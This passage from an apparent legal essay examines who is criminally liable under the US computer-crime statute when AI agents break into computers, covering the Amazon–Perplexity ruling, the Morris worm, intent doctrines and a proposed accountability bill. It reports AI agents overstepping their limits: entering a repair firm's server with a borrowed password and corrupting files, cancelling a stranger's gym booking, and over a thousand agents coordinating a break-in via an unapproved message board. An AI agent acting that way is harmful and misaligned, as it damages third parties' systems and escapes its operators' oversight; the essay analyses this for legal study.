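Amazon also argued that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's computers through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers told the Assistant what to do. The panel replied that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. It concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy 2026) shows that the panel supported this reading with a dictionary and a definition from 18 U.S.C. § 921, a section of the federal firearms laws that defines "whoever" to include companies. Nobody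 seriously thinks Congress meant to prosecute software, so borrowing the definition does little harm. But calling the Assistant a tool does not establish whose tool it is, and Perplexity could be a "whoever" as easily as its customers could. The deciding facts were that the user gave the order and the user's computer made the connection.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that a ruling against Perplexity could expose users to charges of helping it break in. This argument is slightly awkward because the panel's own solution makes the user the main actor. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that readers might violate the hacking law even though their agents can't. A Comet user's protection has to come from his permission to use his own account, and the panel did not decide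 whether Amazon could withdraw that permission by banning the tool.

The ruling left much else undecided. The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The result might be different if a company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers contacted the site directly. A footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service, and the dispute over the user-agent string remained open. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the ruling concerned only Amazon's chance of success on an early record.

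Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on August 18. The Ninth Circuit rejected its latest request on September 10, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers communicated directly with its own, the ruling would lose its main factual support. Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant Muse, with a notice that customers had agreed to Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin observes that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

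### The hobbyist as the person who enters

A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home is in a similar position to the Comet user, but with fewer companies involved. His agent sends requests from his machine, over his connection, with passwords he supplied. If he uses a commercial model, the model company's servers return commands much as Perplexity's did and have no contact with the site. OpenClaw's developers wrote the software but take no part in the session. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, neither the model company nor the developers have accessed anything, so the hobbyist is the only candidate left. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he is the only candidate from the start.

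If he instead rented a server and ran the agent there, the connection would come from a data centre, but he would still control the machine, so this probably changes little. The situation is different when a commercial agent works on its provider's own virtual computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT agent as an example and argues that where a request comes from is a poor long-term test, because the industry is moving agents off users' machines. It would be strange if two people gave the same instruction and one of them had not "accessed" the site just because that person's agent ran in the cloud.

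Accessing a site is not in itself a crime. When a hobbyist sends his agent to an online shop where he has an account, he has permission to be there, and after *Van Buren* a line in the terms of use forbidding AI agents probably does not make the visit a federal crime. His position is weaker if the shop has written to him personally to object, or blocked the agent, and he has found a way around this. *Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit, and he would be in a similar position to the company in that case, which continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop.

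The reasoning is harder to apply when the user never chose the site. Everyone in the Amazon case agreed that customers had sent the Assistant to Amazon, where they had accounts, and the dispute was about whether Amazon's objection mattered. By contrast, the agent looking for a synthesiser diagram plainly entered the repair firm's server without authorization, but it is much less clear whether the hobbyist, who had not heard of the firm, "accessed" the server.

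One answer is that he did, because he started the agent and it was carrying out his request. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's post on the Amazon ruling, offers some support for this. It looks for a connection between a person's purposeful conduct and what the machine did, and finds one in the Amazon case because the agent pursued an objective the user had supplied, even if it chose the means. But the post also says courts should weigh how specific the objective was and how far the result followed from ordinary, foreseeable use. A request to find a wiring diagram specifies what to find but not how to get it. Most people who made that request would expect the agent to search the web and perhaps find nothing.

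The other answer is that nobody accessed the server. The agent can't, because it is a tool, and the hobbyist didn't, because he never directed any act at the server. This follows the Ninth Circuit's wording fairly closely, since the court described a user who directs specific acts and an Assistant that cannot operate "wholly independently". It would also mean that the same entry is a crime if a teenager types the password but not if an agent does, even though the repair firm would find the same intrusion in its logs and have to pay for the same checks.

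Courts will probably decide that the person who runs an agent is the one doing the accessing. They are used to holding people responsible for what they do with tools, and a jury convicted the man who wrote the Morris worm even though he had not picked the individual machines it entered. If so, the requirement that access be intentional will be almost the only thing that separates a careless hobbyist from someone who breaks in on purpose. Techdirt reports a general view that the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were unlikely to violate the CFAA, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

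The gym case raises a further difficulty about gates, because Andrew was allowed to use the booking system and apparently no gate protected other people's places. A court could hold that he had no right to access other people's reservations. It could also treat the missing gate as one that was up, which would mean the reservations were open to him. Most people would say that cancelling a stranger's booking is out of bounds whatever the software allows, so a court that relied on social norms would find the case easier to decide than one that looked only for a technical barrier.

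### Whether to presume that agents are authorized

Wu proposes that, in cases like Amazon's, courts should presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission to be on the site, wherever the software runs. The presumption would fail if the site's operator showed that the provider had used a particular session for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product. The idea comes from the ordinary law of agency, under which a representative has authority to do only what the task requires.

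Wu argues, in part, that a customer who may enter a site does not lose that right by choosing the wrong tool. Amazon's block was aimed at the software that people with valid passwords were using, and Wu regards it as a term of service written in code. Wu also appeals to fair notice. Without a presumption, whether a purchase is a federal crime could depend on which machine the software was running on and whether the site had objected, and a shopper may know neither. Sites could still close accounts, detect automated traffic and sue for breach of contract. Wu points out that nothing in the record shows Amazon closing any customer's account for using the Assistant, and that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites.

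Site owners reply that they bear the risk. In its petition for rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and argued that owners are in the best position to guard against them. Owners have a point, because a shop that sees only Chrome's user-agent string can't take extra care with a visitor that might be an agent. It also can't see the user's instructions, although Wu's test depends on them. Wu answers that the requests do reach the site's servers and that the rest can come out in litigation, which is reasonable to expect of Amazon but not of a gym.

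Amazon also told reporters that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. In a comment on the ruling below McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks why the law should not back up a preference that Amazon expressed so clearly. But he also expects owners to claim too much if it does, and he worries that people will accidentally incur serious liability by not checking whether each site allows them.

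Wu seems to have the stronger argument when a person is using his own account. The owners' best point is that they need to know when a visitor is an agent, but that is a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to treat their users as hackers. The case is different when an agent strays, because an agent can inherit only its user's permission, and the hobbyist had no permission to enter the repair firm's server. If a court asked whom the agent was acting for, the answer would be the hobbyist. Contract law might help Amazon, but it would not help the firm, because the hobbyist had never agreed to the firm's terms or visited its site. His defense would have to be that he never meant to enter.

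## Intent: the Morris worm and agents that go beyond their instructions

A defendant who claims a lack of intent may mean that he didn't intend to enter a computer, or that he didn't intend the damage that followed. The leading American case on this distinction concerns Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who deliberately broke into computers across the country in 1988 but apparently did not want to harm any of them. He lost because the government had to prove only that he intended to get in. The same rule may help a hobbyist whose agent broke into a computer when he did not intend it to, because the government would still have to prove intent to enter.

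### The worm of November 1988

Morris began a doctorate in computer science at Cornell University in the autumn of 1988, and in October he started writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to show how poor computer network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. The internet then connected mainly universities, government bodies and military sites.

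The worm had four ways into a computer. Two relied on bugs, one in the program that handled email and one in "finger", a program for looking up basic information about a computer's users. The third was a feature called trusted hosts, which let someone with privileges on one machine use another without a password. The fourth was guessing passwords, which the 414s had done by hand.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he designed it to use little of a computer's processing time. Because several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, he had the worm check for an existing copy and install itself only if it found none.

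Administrators could have blocked the worm by programming their machines to answer yes falsely to this check, so Morris had it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He expected few checks, and shutting down a computer, which typically happened every week or two, would remove any copies on it. A machine that answered yes seven times between shutdowns would gain only one extra copy, which it could easily handle. But Morris badly underestimated the number of checks. A machine that answered yes 700 times in that period would gain a hundred extra copies, all of them checking other machines in turn.

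He released the worm on November 2 from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He soon saw that it was spreading and reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard. They eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Many machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities had crashed or stopped responding.

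Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was there when people came up with it from someone's guess that 60,000 computers were connected to the internet and that the worm might have infected ten percent of them. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours.

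Estimates of the cost vary even more. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gave a range of $100,000 to $10 million, while a trade group for the antivirus industry, which had a commercial interest in the matter, put it close to $100 million. The Second Circuit gave only the estimated cost for each site, from $200 to more than $53,000. The total didn't affect Morris's guilt, since the offence required just $1,000 in losses and a single badly affected site could lose that much.

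### Why the government did not have to prove that Morris intended the damage

A jury convicted Morris under a provision of the 1986 Act, and the judge gave him probation and a fine. The provision applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents others from using it. The main dispute on appeal was whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the damage. Morris had built the worm to break into computers, so the government had an easy case if it only had to prove that he intended the access. But he had a good defence if it also had to prove that he intended the damage, because he had taken some steps to stop the worm from disrupting anything.

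Morris could point to the Senate committee's description of the provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and to the House committee's description of it as a "malicious damage" felony. The government replied that other parts of the Act state a mental state twice, once for the access and once for the result, so Congress must have had a reason for stating it only once here. Morris answered that those parts do so because they use two different standards, such as knowing access and intent to injure the United States. Where there was only one standard, he argued, Congress could state it once and expect it to cover everything that followed.

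The court rejected this argument by comparing the provision with the one it had replaced. The 1984 version applied to a person who "knowingly accesses" a computer and thereby "knowingly uses, modifies, destroys, or discloses information". In 1986 Congress changed the first "knowingly" to "intentionally" and dropped the second. Because Congress had repeated the standard in 1984, the court concluded from the omission that the government no longer had to prove any mental state for the damage. The court's reasoning is good, although a drafter might also have dropped the second adverb because he thought one was enough.

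The court also drew support from the reason for the change. The Senate committee had preferred "intentionally" because it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and it worried about people who stumbled into someone else's files. The committee's focus on how a person got in hurt Morris, who had got in on purpose, but it is about the most helpful part of the Act's history for someone whose agent has gone beyond its instructions.

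Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send email across the network. The court answered that he had not used the email and finger programs for anything like their intended function, but had found holes in them that let him into computers where he had no account. He had designed the worm to spread to those computers, so it did not matter that he had never picked them individually. A hobbyist who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find would be in the same position as Morris, even if he could not name any of the victims.

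Other defendants tried Morris's main argument and failed. Kerr, in the *New York University Law Review*, cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), about a woman recently fired by a bank in Guam who went back into the building and logged on with an old password. She argued that the government should have to prove she meant to damage the bank's files. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that someone who enters a computer knowing she has no permission already has a wrongful intent, so holding her responsible for the consequences does not punish an innocent person. This reasoning depends entirely on her having chosen to enter the computer.

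### Today's three damage offences

Congress rewrote the provision in the 1990s. It is still at 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5) but now contains three offences, each requiring a different combination of mental states.

- Subparagraph (A) applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causes damage without authorization. He need not enter the computer himself. Emailing someone a virus is enough.
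- Subparagraph (B) applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.
- Subparagraph (C) applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss. The government does not have to prove any mental state for the damage, which makes this the rule from Morris's case in almost its original form.

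"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so deleting a single record can count. "Loss" includes what the victim spends on investigating and repairing the harm. If the offence has a serious result, such as a physical injury or losses of $5,000 within a year, a first offence under (A) carries up to ten years in prison and one under (B) up to five. Congress kept the rule that convicted Morris in (C), but a first offence is now a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year, whereas he had faced up to five.

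Only an outsider can commit the offences in (B) and (C), because they do not cover exceeding authorized access, as the main offence of obtaining information does. Someone who is allowed to use a system but enters a forbidden part of it therefore commits a damage offence only if they intended damage.

The table applies the three offences to Morris, to Andrew (whose agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class) and to the hobbyist who wanted a wiring diagram for his synthesiser. In the hobbyist's case, suppose the repair firm emails him to say his agent has been logging in with the manufacturer's password and corrupting files. He reads the email but leaves the agent running, and it does the same thing again. Andrew lives in Australia, so his row shows how the offences would apply if the events had happened in the United States.

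| Person | (A) Knowing transmission, intentional damage | (B) Intentional entry, reckless damage | (C) Intentional entry, any damage and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Knowing transmission, but probably no intent to damage | Intentional entry; good case for recklessness | Guilty |
| Andrew | Doubtful on both, since he asked a question and wanted the result undone | Probably not guilty, because he was a customer and chose no break-in | Probably not guilty, for the same reasons |
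| Hobbyist who ignored a warning | Transmission arguable; probably no intent to damage | Recklessness clear; entry arguable | Depends on whether the entry was intentional |

Morris would have trouble with (B) because of the one-in-seven rule. He knew that surplus copies could crash a computer, wrote a check to prevent them and then deliberately weakened it. He could reply that he had considered the risk and honestly believed it was small, so he had misjudged it but had not been reckless, and a jury might or might not accept that.

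Andrew's case depends on what he meant when he asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waiting list. If he expected it to remove other people, a prosecutor could argue under (A) that he caused the transmission of a command and intended the damage, which was the loss of somebody's reservation. His request to reverse the cancellation suggests he did not intend this. The offences in (B) and (C) are hard to apply to him whatever he meant, because he had permission to use the booking system.

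The warned hobbyist is the hardest of the three cases. In 1986 the Senate committee defined an intentional act as a person's "conscious objective", which is more than knowing that something will happen. The hobbyist wants a wiring diagram and would be equally satisfied if the agent found it in a library. But he now knows that the agent is breaking in to look for it, and a jury could reasonably decide that by letting it continue he has adopted the break-in as his own method.

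He might also object that he did nothing after the warning, and criminal law seldom punishes people for doing nothing. Britain's House of Lords rejected a similar objection in *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The court upheld his conviction for arson, holding that a person who realises he has started a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it. The decision does not bind American courts, though some of them recognise a similar duty. If such a duty applied to him, he could easily act on it by switching off the agent.

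### Choosing neither the entry nor the damage

The hobbyist had asked for a wiring diagram, and before the email arrived he had chosen neither the entry nor the damage. At worst he was careless, and the committee explicitly said that careless access should not be a crime. The justification in Sablan's case, that the intruder already had a wrongful intent, does not apply to him.

Justice Department policy supports the same conclusion. It requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant, at the time of the access, "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An operator who was asleep when his agent tried the password was not aware of those facts at the time.

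This may be the right result for someone who took reasonable care. It is less attractive as a general rule, because it best protects the operator who never checks what his agent is doing. A conscientious operator who reads the logs every evening soon knows enough to be liable if he keeps running the agent.

Willful blindness is the legal doctrine for people who arrange not to know things. The Supreme Court set out its two requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a copied deep fryer. A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company that copied the fryer had asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him the product was a copy.

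A hobbyist might meet both requirements if he saw signs that his agent was guessing passwords and then turned off its logs to avoid finding out. Someone who never opens the logs would not meet them, because he may suspect nothing and has taken no steps to avoid knowing. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who barely supervised the agent, seems closer to the second case, at least by the operator's own account.

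Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but (B) and (C) require intentional access and (A) requires intentional damage. In a clear case, a court could use the doctrine to find that the hobbyist knew the agent had no permission. Even then, the court would still have to find that he intended the agent to gain access or do damage, which is harder because intention is defined as a conscious objective.

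A recklessness standard would cover many more people. Suppose a hobbyist gives his agent a collection of hacking tools, turns off every approval prompt, tells it never to take no for an answer and leaves for the weekend. He has consciously taken a serious risk that it will break into a computer. But (B) requires the entry to be intentional and applies recklessness only to the damage, so being reckless about the entry is not enough. Similarly, section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes reckless impairment of a computer only if the person knew that the act was unauthorized.

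Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that AI companies can no longer say they did not know what their models can do. He thinks only the company whose agents broke out first could claim to be surprised, because everyone knows after a second, third or fourth incident. He concedes that applying the CFAA could still be complicated.

Kajunju's argument is strongest against a company whose own agents have done this before. It is much weaker against a hobbyist, who may not follow AI news and may run a different model for a different purpose. Knowing that some agents break into computers also looks more like awareness of a risk than knowledge that one's own agent is doing it now. The argument is stronger if the hobbyist has seen his own agent misbehave, as Andrew had before he asked about the waiting list.

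### Replacing the agent with an employee

The most quoted argument for holding someone responsible came out of the break-in at Hugging Face. According to a summary of METR's investigation by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack, and about 700 of them carried it out. METR evaluates AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents, the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

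Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. The sceptics' reason is that nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to hack anyone. A human who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges, and so would a criminal who sent software to do it, but if prosecutors brought a case here, the company would say that no person there had tried to commit a crime.

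Ohm's substitution is effective because it removes the novelty of the software and leaves a planned, coordinated break-in. But it also supplies the one missing element, intent. Under American law, a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company because employees have intentions of their own. To do the same with an agent, the court would first have to decide that software can form criminal intent, and in the Amazon case the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as a tool.

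Ohm seems to recognise this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw a role for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit that role. The substitution is therefore more persuasive as a reason to change the law than as a way to apply existing law.

The employee analogy is even less persuasive for a hobbyist. Outside the special rules for companies, a person who employs someone is not usually guilty of the employee's crimes unless he encouraged them or helped. If Andrew had paid a human assistant to book his classes, and the assistant had broken into the booking system on his own initiative, the police would have charged the assistant. Under the analogy, the person to charge would be an employee who doesn't exist, not Andrew.

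Criminal law has long punished people who commit crimes through someone who cannot be guilty. A person who kills a patient by giving an unsuspecting nurse poisoned medicine to administer commits murder, and lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), applies the same idea to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

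An AI agent can take the nurse's place, since a court does not have to decide whether it has a mind. The doctrine would be useful against the amateur who sent commercial agents into 14 companies if he argued that the software did the hacking. But it can attribute the software's act only to a person who already has the intent, so it does not help with the synthesiser diagram. The poisoner wanted the patient dead before he met the nurse, whereas the hobbyist never wanted anyone to enter the repair firm's server.

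### Fault in the design of the agent

A proposal called Operational Agency instead looks for evidence of fault in how people built and configured the agent. A court would examine how single-mindedly the agent pursues its goals, how well it predicts the consequences of its actions and what safeguards restrict it, and would treat these features as evidence of the intentions, foresight and care of the people behind it. The agent would not become a legal person or a defendant.

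Much of the evidence against Morris was the worm itself. The judges inferred that he meant to enter computers without permission partly because he had designed it to guess passwords and spread to machines where he had no account. He also programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported already having a copy, which shows that he expected administrators to resist the worm and planned to get past them. A prosecutor could read a hobbyist's instruction file in the same way. "Find this diagram in public sources and ask me before logging in anywhere" suggests a careful person, while "don't come back without it" suggests someone less concerned about whether the agent has permission.

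But an instruction file is much less specific than a worm. Morris wrote every line that broke into a computer, whereas a hobbyist writes a page of general advice for a model and software that other people made, often with default settings he has never looked at. A court may learn more about the developers from the design than about him. MJ Rathbun's file is even harder to interpret, because the agent rewrote it over time. And poor safeguards mostly suggest carelessness, so the evidence would often be enough for a civil claim but not enough to prove the intent that the CFAA requires.

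### The AI Agent Accountability Act

All of these approaches apply the law's existing mental-state requirements to a new situation, but Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed changing the requirements. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, the day after Ohm testified to the subcommittee that Hawley chairs. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the act would hold both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking incidents.

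The bill would amend the CFAA. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, an operator would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face both if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and had failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA.

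Roll Call describes the standards more simply, with AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The difference between the two accounts matters for a hobbyist. If an operator must know that his agent will cause damage, the bill adds little to present law and would mainly affect people like the hobbyist who ignored the repair firm's email. If reckless deployment is enough, the bill fills much of the gap, because a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that the operator intended any entry. 葉's wording is a Chinese translation of an American legal standard, so Roll Call's version may be closer to the original.

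Even a standard of reckless deployment would not cover some hobbyists. The one who asked for a wiring diagram, with ordinary settings and no earlier trouble, probably did not know he was taking a serious risk, but the one who gave his agent hacking tools and left for the weekend did know. Andrew would be somewhere between them. A prosecutor would stress that his agent had already got around one of the gym's rules, and Andrew would answer that getting around a limit on advance bookings is very different from hacking.

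The standard for developers is lower, at least as 葉 reports it. "Should have known" describes negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and lawmakers do not often punish negligence with prison. The requirement that the agent be capable of hacking would exclude few agents, since a model that can write good software can usually find some of the flaws in other people's software. Most cases would depend on which safeguards were reasonable, which is difficult to decide for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them.

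Some hobbyists could be developers too. Many of OpenClaw's contributors probably work on it in their spare time. If the bill treats everyone who helps make an agent as its developer, a volunteer who wrote a browsing tool might face a stricter standard than the person who used it to get into someone else's server. A sensible drafter would avoid this by defining "developer" with some care.

The bill probably applies to hobbyists as operators. Roll Call refers to "users", and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models liable. 葉 mentions no exemption for people who run agents at home. But the senators talked mainly about large companies. Hawley's examples were agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, and Murphy said executives might go to jail.

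Congress wrote the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with amateurs in mind, and its $1,000 loss threshold gave harmless pranksters some protection. A bill aimed at OpenAI might not protect them at all, and it could be easier to enforce against a hobbyist with one computer and no lawyer than against the companies it targets.

Accounts of the bill's status in early October differ. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Either way, the bill was at the start of the legislative process, and the political climate was unfavorable. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators had just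 blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which he signed with the heads of AI companies on September 29, and Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party.

Bailey's more basic doubt about amending the CFAA was that such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could meet his objection by making it a crime to release any program, with or without AI, while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's computers. The same rule would then cover Morris's worm and the agent left alone for the weekend. It might also cover a student whose badly written web crawler gets past a login page, if he noticed the risk and ran it anyway. That student resembles the careless people Congress decided to leave out in 1986.

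## How prosecutors and judges have treated people who meant no harm

Congress largely left it to prosecutors and judges to distinguish between careless, curious and malicious people. Prosecutors decide whom to charge and with what, and judges usually have a wide choice of sentence. Most of the well-known amateurs of the 1980s got probation. The heavier burdens often came before any verdict, through confiscated equipment, legal fees and the threat of decades in prison.

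### Sentences in the 1980s and 1990s

When the FBI caught the 414s, there was no federal computer crime law to charge them under. A maker of a documentary about the group told Wisconsin Public Radio that prosecutors were torn between making an example of them with felony wire fraud charges and not ruining their lives. They settled on charging three members with making harassing telephone calls. One of the three, Winslow (2015), recalls in *I hacked into a nuclear facility in the '80s. You're welcome* that the maximum sentence was six months in prison and a $500 fine. He told the judge that he was about to become a father. He got two years' probation, a $500 fine and a ban on owning a modem during probation, and the court was to expunge his record. Neal Patrick, who was 17, was not charged.

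Other young intruders fared worse. Ronald Austin, a 21-year-old physics student, got into the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, from his home computer. A California judge convicted him of 12 felonies in 1985, and he faced up to six years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Gets Probation for Tap of Computer Network*, he spent time in custody before the judge gave him three years' probation and 600 hours of community service. Herbert Zinn, an 18-year-old from Chicago, went to prison for copying 55 programs from military and AT&T computers. *Chicago Phreak Gets Prison Term* (TELECOM Moderator, 1989) reports a sentence of nine months and a $10,000 fine under the CFAA.

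Zinn was sentenced more than a year before Robert Morris, so the common description of Morris as the first person convicted under the Act is probably wrong. An Associated Press story in The Roanoke Times (1990) made the narrower claim that Morris was the first person convicted of breaking into a federal network and preventing its authorized use. It also said prosecutors had asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

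Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the sentencing, describes a much milder prosecutor in Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990). In his account, the prosecutor spoke briefly, accepted that the judge might depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, and hoped Morris would spend some time in jail. The guidelines assign points to a crime and convert the total into a range of months. A report for the court had classed the worm as fraud, added points for special skill, and calculated a sentence of just under two years. The defence objected that Morris had not deceived anyone out of greed, and that destruction of property was a closer match.

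Judge Howard Munson decided that none of the sentencing guidelines fit the case. He gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine, with no restitution. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* puts the fine at $10,050 plus the costs of supervision. Kestenbaum thought that judges care less about retribution than about what a defendant will do next, and that Morris was very unlikely to release another worm. So Morris's lack of any wish to do harm probably helped keep him out of prison, though it did not prevent his conviction.

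Meaning no harm did not help everyone as much. Randal Schwartz, a programmer well known for his work on the Perl language, ran a password-guessing program at Intel while he was a contractor there, and said he was looking for weak passwords. An Oregon jury convicted him of three felonies under state law in 1995. A post on the mailing list Intrusion Detection Systems contrasts his sentence with Morris's. Schwartz got five years' probation, 480 hours of community service, a suspended 90-day jail term and an order to pay Intel $68,000, and his legal fees were approaching $200,000. The post's writer knew of no real damage outside Intel, and perhaps none inside it.

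### The raids of 1990

In 1988 a hacker named Robert Riggs copied a document about administering the 911 emergency service from a BellSouth computer. He sent it to Craig Neidorf, a student at the University of Missouri who helped run *Phrack*, an electronic newsletter about telephone and computer systems. Neidorf removed the confidentiality notice, names and phone numbers, cut the text by more than half and published it in February 1989. The Secret Service, which investigates some computer crime, began looking for copies.

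One copy had been on a bulletin board that Loyd Blankenship ran from his home in Austin, Texas. Blankenship worked for Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games, and on March 1, 1990 agents searched the company too. They took three computers and more than 300 disks, including drafts of a book due out within weeks. According to *Judge's Decision in SJ Games vs. Secret Service* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas), nobody ever had grounds to suspect the company. Its bulletin board jokingly welcomed callers to the secret computer system of "the world's oldest and largest secret conspiracy," and the lead agent had apparently misunderstood the greeting.

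The agent admitted that the Secret Service could have copied everything and returned it within eight days. The Secret Service kept most of the material until late June, and the company laid off eight people. The judge called the warrant application "simply sloppy" but lawful. He found that the Secret Service had broken two other laws, one protecting publishers' materials and the other protecting stored email. He counted $8,781 in expenses and $42,259 in lost profit. According to Steve Jackson Games' *Press Releases issued at end of SJ Games v. Secret Service*, he awarded more than $50,000 in damages plus lawyers' fees. Nobody, including Blankenship, had been charged by the time of the ruling, three years after the raid.

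By June 1990, Neidorf faced ten felony counts with a combined maximum of 65 years in prison. Prosecutors said the document was worth $23,900 and would help hackers disrupt 911 calls. Denning, an expert witness for the defence, describes the case in *The United States vs. Craig Neidorf* (1991). Neidorf's lawyer showed a telephone company witness two reports that anyone could order from a toll-free number for $13 and $21. The witness agreed that both contained more about the system than *Phrack* had published. Prosecutors discussed a plea to a misdemeanour, which Neidorf refused, and then dropped all the charges on the fifth day of the trial. He and his family had to pay $100,000 in costs.

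Denning thought *Phrack* deserved some blame. One of its guides told readers not to damage systems on purpose, but also that there was no thrill like getting into their first one. But she argued that publishing such material was legal, and that prosecutors had accepted the telephone company's word about the document. The affidavit for the Austin raid had put the document's value even higher, at $79,449.

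Operation Sundevil, led from Arizona, was a separate investigation, though people often treat the Jackson raid as part of it. On May 8, 1990, about 150 Secret Service agents and police served 27 search warrants in a dozen cities and took some 40 computer systems and 23,000 disks. Investigators were looking for a trade in stolen credit card and telephone card numbers, so the suspects were not just curious. But *Government Targets Computer Hackers* (Associated Press, 1990) reports that the searches led to no arrests for computer crime. *Why 'The Legion of Doom' Has Little Fear of the Feds* (Lewyn and Schwartz, 1991) found only one indictment nearly a year later. A Secret Service official told Lewyn and Schwartz, speaking of the disks, that "the magnitude overwhelmed us."

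These cases led three people to found the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF): Mitch Kapor, who had run the software company Lotus; John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems; and John Perry Barlow, a rancher and lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Barlow later wrote that they were more interested in defending the Constitution than "any digital miscreants". According to EFF, they announced the organisation in 1990 on the same day as the Steve Jackson lawsuit. Amateurs in trouble could now ask EFF for a lawyer, although it could take only a few cases.

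### Aaron Swartz and Aaron's Law

The case that came closest to changing the CFAA involved Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for free access to research. In late 2010 and early 2011 he used the network at MIT to download more than four million articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, he changed the addresses that identified it, and he eventually connected it directly to the network in a wiring closet. JSTOR settled with him and did not want a prosecution, but federal prosecutors charged him.

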